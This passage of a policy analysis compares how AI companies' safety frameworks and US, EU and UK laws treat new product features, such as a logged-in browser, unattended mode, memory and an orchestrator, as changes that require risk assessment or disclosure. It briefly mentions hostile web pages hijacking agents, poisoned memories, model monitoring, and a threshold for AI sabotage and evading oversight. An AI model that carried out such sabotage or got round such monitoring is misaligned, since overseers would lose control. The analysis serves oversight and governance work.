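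Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations at what it calls trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. Neither example mentions affordances, although the EU Code allows them as a trigger. The second example could still cover a new tool, if someone at the company first recognises that the tool changes the risk.

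An updated model report may not be public. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other documents when a model launches, but makes no similar promise for updates caused by an integration. The most specific commitment about features may therefore lead only to a confidential report to regulators.

California law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review. The document OpenAI uses as its framework under that law has no criterion for a substantial modification. Its rule about integrations does not provide one, because OpenAI applies that rule to models under EU law.

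When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, the framework requires it to record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. This requirement could help with features if OpenAI used it more widely. For a browser agent, such conditions might include switching on memory or removing the approval prompts. If OpenAI published the conditions, outsiders would know in advance which changes to look for, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

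### Google's test for a substantial modification

Google defines "substantial modification" in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026. It fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. A later version counts as a substantial modification if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google also believes that this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

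Google usually checks for such an improvement when it finishes a post-training run, a round of training that follows a model's initial training. It considers the model's size, its origins, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. If the improvement might matter for severe risk, Google may also run short versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

Google compares each version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment, which captures small gains that add up over several updates. A rule that compared each version only with the one before it could miss a large total change. Google's procedure therefore suits a company that keeps training the same model.

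But the procedure can miss features A, B and C. When the company in the example adds a browser in March, it hasn't finished a training run, so it has no new version to check. If it ran the check anyway, the model's benchmark scores might be the same as in January. The added risk from hostile pages doesn't make the browser a substantial modification under Google's test, because that risk doesn't come from an increase in capability.

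The unattended mode raises the same problem more sharply, because all it does is remove a human check. Memory might eventually improve a system's performance, but the improvement would come from information users supply after launch, not from a new training run.

Google's definitions make the rule harder to read broadly. The framework treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and defines external deployment as releasing a model to people outside Google. A new setting in a product that customers already use doesn't fit very well as either a new version or a new release.

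Google does consider systems in other parts of the framework. Its testers try to use suitable scaffolds and enough computing power to estimate what systems built with the model will be able to do, which may cover feature D before launch. Google also considers affordances when it identifies risks, and it expects any large acceleration of AI research to come from models integrated into workflows, not from a model alone.

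A feature can also matter when a model has already reached one of Google's danger levels. The safeguards at that point may include monitoring or limits on affordances, and a feature that removed one of them ought to prompt Google to update its risk assessment. However, the framework says only that Google "may" update the assessment after incidents or other evidence from use, and that evidence arrives after customers have the feature.

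As a further exception, the framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment when it gives a small group of trusted testers early access to a model, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. That is sensible for a closed test with a few experts. But the framework gives no numerical limit on the group's size, which matters for features that companies introduce gradually.

Google's commitment to disclose is narrower than OpenAI's. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities and may also tell other organisations. Google does not promise in its framework to report publicly on new models or new features, although in practice it publishes model cards.

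### Anthropic's move from triggers to periodic reports

Anthropic's rule used to be more mechanical. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from the 2026 policy, tripling both produces a ninefold increase.

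Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, called for a full assessment if a model's results on risk-related tests suggested at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model. It also called for a full assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, up from three months previously.

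The fourfold rule could catch a series of small changes. Three improvements, each equivalent to 1.6 times as much compute, would together be equivalent to about 4.1 times as much (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6), enough to require an assessment. Some of these improvements could in principle come from scaffolds, but it is hard to estimate how much compute a new tool is equivalent to. Anthropic measured elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

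With a six-month schedule, nobody needs to decide whether a particular feature is important. But if launches were spread evenly over the period, the average feature would wait three months for new tests, and one launched the day after an assessment would wait almost six. The tests also measured severe capabilities, so they could have shown what the orchestrator added but would have revealed little about stolen emails or poisoned memories.

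Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with a new version that it said would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned at the time to publish every three to six months. They describe the safety of its models at the time of publication and explain how the models' capabilities, the possible threats and the active safeguards fit together. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review them.

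Risk Reports are better suited to disclosing changes in deployment features than the old capability tests were. A report on the overall level of risk has to cover the safeguards in place and how people can use the models, and both can change without new weights. For example, Anthropic says the details of its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons may change, and that it will publish updates in its Risk Reports. If it replaced a filter between model releases, readers should eventually learn about it.

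One of the policy's thresholds depends partly on deployment. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. A company could move towards this threshold by giving an existing model more access and responsibility. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained, and perhaps later in governments. An unattended agent with access to a laboratory's training systems might come close to the threshold, but an agent using a consumer's logged-in browser would not.

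The disadvantage is that a periodic report describes the situation only as of the date Anthropic publishes it. If the company launches an unattended mode two weeks after one report and publishes the next report five months after the first, customers will have used the feature for about four and a half months before a report can discuss it. The old six-month clock had a similar delay, so the 2026 policy has not made the delay much worse. But neither policy gives customers information at launch.

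The consequences of an assessment have also changed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A Risk Report may therefore contain more information than the old assessments but place weaker limits on what the company does next.

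Anthropic handles legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published for California's law. The 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the law's definitions of catastrophic risk to documents of this kind. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it also proposed federal legislation that would require companies to update their published documents if they substantially modified a model. This wording is nearly the same as California's and covers features just as poorly, because a company can change a product greatly without modifying the model.

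### Microsoft and Amazon

Under its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft reassesses covered models at least every six months, a schedule similar to Anthropic's old one. The reassessment accounts for improvements made after training, specifically including tooling, so a strong orchestrator should affect the next assessment. Amazon's 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework has better timing because it commits the company to evaluate deployed models again before major updates that could meaningfully enhance their underlying capabilities.

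Both rules are about increases in capability, so neither would clearly apply to an unattended mode that gave a model no new skill, or to a browser that mainly increased the model's exposure to attacks. Because Amazon's rule refers to "underlying" capabilities, it is also unclear whether that rule covers scaffolds at all.

### How far the frameworks bind a company

Even a clause that mentions features may not require a company to do much about them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue this in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They compared what the framework requires, encourages, discourages or allows with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that it calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. They concluded that it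 guarantees no particular mitigation.

The text gives them considerable support. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI calls its detailed list of safeguards illustrative. It may also adjust its protections if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but it would have to acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work.

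The same weakness affects the clause on new features. OpenAI itself decides what counts as "significant", "reasonably applicable" and "major". Even a company acting in good faith could decide differently in a busy week before a launch than in a careful review afterwards.

A framework can influence a company without guaranteeing an outcome. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent led to extra safeguards. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. These steps were expensive, though concern about a recent security incident also contributed to them.

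The same episode shows that events can match a framework's wording only loosely. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after it had determined that Astra might have reached that level, and it released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but outsiders had to judge the release against a framework that the company itself considered out of date.

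The rewrite could improve how the framework treats features. OpenAI says the new framework should better reflect the environments in which future models operate, and access to tools already triggers some of its internal rules. Since August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, including outside training and testing. This rule depends on both the model's capability and what the system around it can do, the combination that matters for a browser or an orchestrator.

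Much of OpenAI's recent attention has moved to an earlier stage, model training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to formalise this. Such documents could reveal dangerous behaviour before a model is finished, but they would not help with a feature that involves no training.

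### The frameworks applied to the four features

The table applies the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the four example features. "Assess" means the framework commits the company to examine the changed system for severe risks, and "publish" means it commits the company to tell the public. The table assumes that the company sells the product in the EU and that the model has already reached a danger level, so safeguards are in place. For a less capable model, most of the answers about assessment would be closer to "no".

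| Framework | Duty | A: logged-in browser | B: unattended mode | C: memory | D: orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Assess | Possibly, if safeguards depend on limited access | Probably, if safeguards depend on human oversight | Possibly, if safeguards depend on the model being unable to persist | Probably, if it is stronger than the scaffolds already tested |
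| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Publish | Only if OpenAI considers it a major deployment | Only if OpenAI considers it a major deployment | Only if OpenAI considers it a major deployment | Only if OpenAI considers it a major deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Assess | If the integration materially undermines the case for accepting severe risks | If the new use materially undermines that case | Unlikely | Probably, if severe capabilities rise |
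| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Publish | No clear duty between model launches | No clear duty between model launches | No clear duty between model launches | No clear duty between model launches |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Assess | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty at launch, but earlier tests should use strong scaffolds |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Publish | No | No | No | No |
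| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Assess | In the next Risk Report, if it affects catastrophic risk | In the next Risk Report, if it affects catastrophic risk | Unlikely to affect catastrophic risk | In the next Risk Report, if it affects catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish | With that report, not at launch | With that report, not at launch | Unlikely | With that report, not at launch |

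## What the law counts as a reportable change

California, New York and Illinois require a public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model, but giving a model a browser or letting it run unattended probably doesn't count. The EU's Code of Practice covers features much better. Its grounds for updating a risk report include new tools and more computing power, although the full report goes only to the regulator. European and British laws on online platforms contain the clearest duties to assess a feature before launch, but they apply to only some AI products.

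### California's undefined trigger

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duty, which requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers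 can meet these requirements with a system card that contains the same information.

The statute does not define "substantially modified". Instead, paragraph (a)(6) requires large developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Google's framework has a test based on capability gains, while OpenAI's has no criterion. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

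Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and a breach can cost them up to $1 million. A company could therefore make feature B, the unattended mode, reportable by stating in its framework that removing approval prompts counts as a substantial modification. It has little reason to do so, because a broad criterion creates legal exposure that a narrow one avoids, and the law sets no minimum for how broad the criterion must be.

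### Whether a scaffold is part of the model

If a company's framework doesn't settle whether a change is reportable, the answer depends on what the law means by a model. The definitions in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, give some support to each of two plausible readings.

The broad reading starts from the definition of an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The EU AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words. A browser agent is a machine-based system, and an unattended mode changes its level of autonomy. On this reading, a company that builds a powerful scaffold around a model has modified the model, even though its weights are the same.

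The narrow reading starts from the term "frontier model" in the reporting duty. A frontier model is a foundation model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, including computing for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both kinds of training, so "other material modifications" may cover only training too. Adding a browser uses no training compute. The act also defines deployment to include offering a model for "combination with other software", which suggests the other software is separate from the model.

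Defenders of the broad reading can fairly reply that the compute test determines which models the law covers and needn't determine what counts as modifying a covered model. A car may qualify for a tax because of its engine size, but replacing its brakes still modifies the car.

Even so, the narrow reading is probably better, partly because California has written a broader trigger elsewhere. The California Legislature's digest of SB 53 describes an older law that requires developers to document their training data before releasing a generative AI "system or service" or a substantial modification to one. Substantial modifications include updates that materially change functionality or performance. All four example features could qualify, although the required document would cover training data and not hostile web pages. Legislators could have used similar wording in SB 53 if they had wanted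 it to cover product changes.

The narrow reading has the odd result that feature B, the unattended mode, can create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense without creating a duty to publish a new report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, carried out by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack falls outside this category if a person approves every step, but removing the approval prompts could bring the same attack inside it.

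Under the broad reading, a report on feature A, the logged-in browser, would state its intended uses and restrictions, but the required risk summaries would cover only catastrophic risks. The company wouldn't have to tell customers how often hostile pages succeed in stealing a user's email.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which could matter after a feature launches. Suppose a company's website says a catastrophic cyberattack is unlikely because a person approves every consequential action. If the company later removes those approvals, the statement becomes false. The company would then have a strong reason to correct the page, though the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

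### Summaries of internal use

California also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The duty applies whether or not the developer has modified a model.

Feature D, the orchestrator, shows why this could be useful. A company might run 50 copies of a model on its own research for months before selling the product. If it assesses the catastrophic risk from this internal use, the state should receive a summary within about three months. When the company later sells the same orchestrator with unchanged weights, it may not have to disclose anything to the public.

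The duty covers summaries of "any assessment", so a company that hasn't assessed a new internal tool has nothing to summarise. The company's framework must still describe how it assesses and manages internal risks, including the risk of a model getting around oversight, which makes the question harder to ignore. The summaries can help officials notice a change in internal use, but they are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, so customers and outside researchers won't see them.

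### New York and Illinois

New York copied much of California's approach when it amended its RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act did not require a transparency report. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares SB 53's trigger, its definition of an AI model and its requirement that large developers explain when they consider a model substantially modified, so the argument about scaffolds applies to both laws.

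New York has a better way than California to settle whether a feature change counts as a substantial modification. Its act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for example, issue a rule that removing human approval from a widely used agent is a substantial modification. Developers might challenge a rule that defined "model" too broadly, but a separate publication requirement for major features would be easier to defend. In California, the Department of Technology must review some of SB 53's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" isn't among them, and the department can only make recommendations.

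Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Like California's law, it requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model. The risk summaries must be in a machine-readable format. The act doesn't define an AI model, so the broad reading lacks its strongest textual support in Illinois. The rest of the wording is close enough to California's that the narrow reading is probably right there too.

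The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. The statute applies the 2028 date only to frameworks and audits, so transparency reports seem to be due from 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as putting them in 2028 too. For a year, Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring companies to explain what they think "substantially modified" means. Large developers subject to California's law must already explain it there.

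Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, also starting in 2028. The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's transparency requirements, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. If a company's framework treated major autonomy changes as substantial modifications, an auditor could check whether the company reported them. If the framework didn't address these changes or defined substantial modifications narrowly, the auditor would have little to check, because the audit covers compliance and not the quality of the company's definition.

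None of the three laws clearly covers a scaffold built by a company other than the model's developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a start-up that used a frontier model through an API to build its own version of feature D would have no obligations under New York's law, because firms that only build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

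An earlier draft of Illinois Senate Bill 315 would have excused a model's original developer from responsibility for versions modified by outsiders. It would have applied to an outsider only if the outsider qualified as a frontier developer for the modified version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted this passage, and the final act doesn't mention the issue.

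### When the EU Code requires an update

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice deals with features much more directly. A company may decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026.

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The chairs who drafted the chapter wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Each company writes a Model Report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable.

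Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rule for updates in Measure 7.6. Developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for accepting the model's risks. The examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances, such as through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute"
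- a material change in how people use the model or in its "integrations into AI systems"
- a serious incident or near miss
- one of the conditions under which the developer said in advance that its case would fail

The first example fits features A and D almost exactly, because A gives the model a new tool and D greatly increases inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it runs. Feature B also fits, because an appendix lists the level of human oversight among the affordances and other sources of risk that developers must consider. Memory fits less obviously, but it could change a model's tendencies, for instance by making it more likely to agree with a user, and it is arguably a new integration.

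The word "materially" still excludes many changes. The Code covers systemic risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market. It lists four that every developer must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A browser that sometimes buys the wrong item won't require an update. Memory is more likely to qualify under the Code than under the companies' own frameworks, because the Code's description of harmful manipulation includes personalised targeting and influence over many turns of conversation.

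### Timing under the Code

If a developer deliberately changes a model and puts the change on the market, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before launch. If the update is required for another reason, such as a newly discovered weakness, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

Under what seems to be the stronger reading of the Code, a company that adds a browser or removes approval prompts has deliberately released a different version of the same model, and must complete the assessment first. The glossary counts "versions with access to different tools" and versions with different safety measures as versions of the same model. A company might argue that a browser changes only the system around the model, so the looser deadline applies. One of the Code's recitals supports this argument, because it limits the chapter to models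 "and not AI systems".

A company can reduce the work by planning ahead. The Code requires developers to test models with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect people to use, including integrations they have planned or are considering. Suppose a company planned in January to launch a browser in March, tested the model with it, and included the results in its original January report. The March launch might not undermine anything in that report. If the company only thought of the browser in February, the January report probably wouldn't cover it.

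The Code also requires an updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions similar to those in OpenAI's framework. But its exception for unchanged models is narrower than OpenAI's, because the model's tendencies and affordances must be unchanged as well as its capabilities. A developer that gives a model a browser in March can't use this exception in July, even if the model scores the same on every test.

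### Who sees the updated report

The developer must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If it approves an update on a Monday and launches the feature on Tuesday, the office may not see the report until the following Monday. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim version. The Code thus requires an assessment before launch but doesn't ensure that a regulator has read it by then.

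The public gets less information than the AI Office. Developers publish a summary of the report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove commercially sensitive details. A company could reasonably conclude that customers need to know about a new unattended mode, or that telling the AI Office is enough. If it told only the AI Office, outsiders would struggle to challenge that decision, since they might not know that an update exists.

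The full report is supposed to contain useful information about the versions on the market, how their safeguards differ, the system prompt, and how the company assumes people will integrate the model into other systems. A short public list of the versions and their safeguards would show when a feature had changed the product and would give attackers little help.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

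The European Commission uses a very different test to decide when a company that changes another developer's model takes on that developer's legal duties. Its *General FAQ* gives the threshold as a change that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this is an indicative measure of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

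If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁶ of its own on the modification, enough to train from scratch what California defines as a frontier model. A scaffold uses none of these operations, so a start-up could build all four features around someone else's model and its count would still be zero.

The compute threshold is easy to apply, but it measures a cause of risk that has little to do with features. It also covers only outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further development by the original company is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. The Code's rule on updates therefore matters much more for the original company than the threshold does.

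The original developer may also have to respond to what customers build. A material change in integrations is a ground for updating the report, and the Code doesn't limit this to the developer's own products. If a start-up's orchestrator made a model far better at hacking, the developer might have to reassess the model. But if the start-up ran the orchestrator privately, the developer might not find out for months.

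### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI apply to the whole system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some law enforcement work. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

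Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the provider didn't foresee or plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change can meet this definition even if the model's weights stay the same.

Suppose a system ranks job applicants and a recruiter must approve each rejection. If the provider changes the system to reject applicants automatically, the change may affect compliance with the requirement for effective human oversight. The provider would then need a new assessment, even though the model ranks applicants as before. But if the first assessment already covered an automatic mode, switching it on later might not require a new one.

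This is a good test for feature B, but it applies to few of the products discussed so far. A general-purpose browser that buys groceries isn't high-risk merely because it can spend money. Most providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so a new assessment doesn't necessarily produce a public report. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

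### Duties triggered by a new function

The risk assessment duty in Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act does not depend on what counts as a model. The largest online platforms and search engines must assess their systemic risks every year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

The risks covered by Article 34 include the spread of illegal content and harm to privacy, elections, children and people's mental well-being. This list fits memory features better than American legal definitions of catastrophic risk do. A memory feature that made a chatbot less willing to challenge a vulnerable user could matter under Article 34 even if it never contributed to a single large disaster.

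The duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated, after they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, but a large user count doesn't trigger the duty without a designation. A coding agent used by a few million developers would be far below the threshold.

Platforms send their risk assessments to the Commission and must publish them within three months of receiving the related audit report. Users may therefore not read about a new function until long after it launches. The published version can also omit confidential information.

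The UK's Online Safety Act has a lower trigger. Before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation, a provider must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risks to them. Guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, points to changes that affect many users, reach vulnerable groups or weaken existing safety measures. Removing a safeguard can therefore count, even if the service gains no new ability.

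The act also covers many more companies than Article 34, because it has no general minimum size. But it mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that searches many websites may be covered, while one that only talks privately to its user may not be. The British government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content. Even then, the duties would poorly fit a case where a coding agent deletes a company's database, because the deletion is neither illegal content nor a danger to children.

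Providers must keep a written record of each assessment. Only services in the act's top categories have to publish a summary, so only the company and Ofcom see most of these records.

### Grok's image-editing feature

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the platform with xAI's Grok. People used it to undress strangers. They could take a photograph someone else had posted, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or less, and have the result appear publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

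On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. Five days later, it said it had stopped all users from using that account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, partly over whether X had updated its risk assessments before making a significant change to its service. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January, partly over whether X had assessed Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. By the end of February, neither regulator had announced a finding on these questions.

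Both regulators could begin without knowing whether xAI had changed any weights. Much of the new risk came from placing an image editor beside other people's photographs and showing the results to a large audience. Anyone assessing that design could have anticipated the misuse, since "nudification" apps were already a well-known problem.

The American frontier laws would probably have required nothing at this launch. Even if the feature counted as a substantial modification, sexualised images aren't among the catastrophic incidents those laws describe. The EU Code lists sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images among the examples developers should consider, but the risk would have to be specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler image tools can produce such pictures.

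The case also shows the limits of a duty to assess risks. The laws required X to examine them before launch, but users had no right to see the results at that point, and regulators opened investigations only after the images had spread.

### The laws applied to the four features

The table applies to a large company whose model exceeds the American and European compute thresholds. The rows for the high-risk rules and the two platform laws apply only if the product also falls within the scope of those laws, and most agents currently don't.

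| Law and duty | A: logged-in browser | B: unattended mode | C: memory | D: orchestrator | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: transparency report | Probably not | Probably not, unless the company's framework says so | Probably not | Probably not, unless the company's framework says so | The public |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315: summary of internal use | If the company uses it internally and assesses catastrophic risk | If the company uses it internally and assesses catastrophic risk | Unlikely to matter for catastrophic risk | If the company uses it internally and assesses catastrophic risk | State officials |
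| EU Code: updated Model Report | Yes, if the new access materially affects systemic risk | Yes, if the loss of oversight materially affects systemic risk | Possibly, if it increases the risk of manipulation | Probably, unless earlier tests covered it | The AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
| Commission guideline: duties for outside modifiers | No | No | No | No | Nobody |
| AI Act: new assessment of a high-risk system | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Probably, if unplanned, because human oversight is a requirement | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Mostly the provider, and authorities on request |
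| Digital Services Act: assessment before launch | If it critically affects the platform's risks | If it critically affects the platform's risks | Possibly, through privacy or mental well-being | If it critically affects the platform's risks | The Commission, and the public later |
| Online Safety Act: assessment before a significant change | If it affects illegal content or children | If it weakens protection against illegal content or harm to children | Possibly, for services that children use | If it affects illegal content or children | Ofcom, with public summaries from some services |

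## Tests for when a change is material

A change is material if it is important enough to require disclosure. Most of the frameworks and laws described so far use words like "significant" or "materially" without explaining how to apply them. Regulators of company shares, medical devices and nuclear plants have worked on the same problem for decades, and AI rules could borrow their tests. A test can fail by missing a change people needed to know about, or by requiring a report on one that makes no difference.

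### Importance to a reasonable decision-maker

Under US securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to the person making a decision. In 1969, shareholders of TSC Industries voted on whether to sell the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of it. One shareholder sued, arguing that the statement sent to voters left out facts about National's control and the value of its offer. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder ...".

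A lower court had treated any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important as material. The Supreme Court rejected this test because managers who feared lawsuits could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Disclosing the omitted fact doesn't have to change anyone's vote, but it must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". The statement to TSC's shareholders hadn't mentioned that National's executives chaired TSC's board and its executive committee. But it had disclosed that National held a 34% stake and had five nominees among the ten directors, so the Court did not treat the omission as obviously important.

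For an AI product, the equivalent decision is whether to switch a feature on and which accounts to connect. A customer would probably want to know how often hostile web pages hijack feature A, the logged-in browser. If the company had already published that figure, disclosing a second browser with the same permissions and results would add little to the total mix of information.

Most risks from a feature are uncertain, and a later case covers uncertain events. Basic Incorporated denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to merge in December 1978. In its opinion, excerpted in Open Textbooks' *Duty to Disclose Material Information* (2016), the Court weighed the "indicated probability" of an event against its "anticipated magnitude". An unlikely event can therefore be material if it would be serious enough.

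NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* raises two problems with this test. The Court didn't say how large the combination of probability and magnitude must be, and probability is hard to judge fairly afterwards, because someone who knows that an attack happened tends to overestimate how likely it looked before. For AI, choosing the decision-maker is also difficult. Shareholders mostly bear the losses from their own decisions, but a customer who buys a powerful hacking tool doesn't bear its victims' losses, so a test based only on customers' interests would miss harm to outsiders.

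### Effect on safety

Before selling many kinds of medical device in the United States, a manufacturer must submit a notification called a 510(k) and wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear it. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (FDA, 2017) explains when a software change to an existing device requires a new 510(k). FDA's regulation requires one for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" and for a major change in the device's intended use.

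The manufacturer first assesses new risks and changes to existing ones, including unintended effects. For example, upgrading a device's operating system might break the software that controls its hardware. The law firm Sidley (2017) notes that if a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer will probably still need to submit a new 510(k), even when its tests succeed and show nothing unexpected.

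An AI company under this rule couldn't avoid disclosing a browser by reporting that the browser had passed a prompt-injection test. That seems right, since attackers keep finding methods that the test didn't include. However, "could" and "significantly" leave a lot of room for disagreement, and the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted them differently.

The test also covers changes that affect safety "either positively or negatively", so a much better safeguard may need a submission too, and waiting for clearance could delay it. A duty only to publish would be less of a burden, but it would still produce some reports about changes that raise no concerns. Manufacturers don't submit anything for smaller changes, but they must review and document them and show the records to FDA investigators on request.

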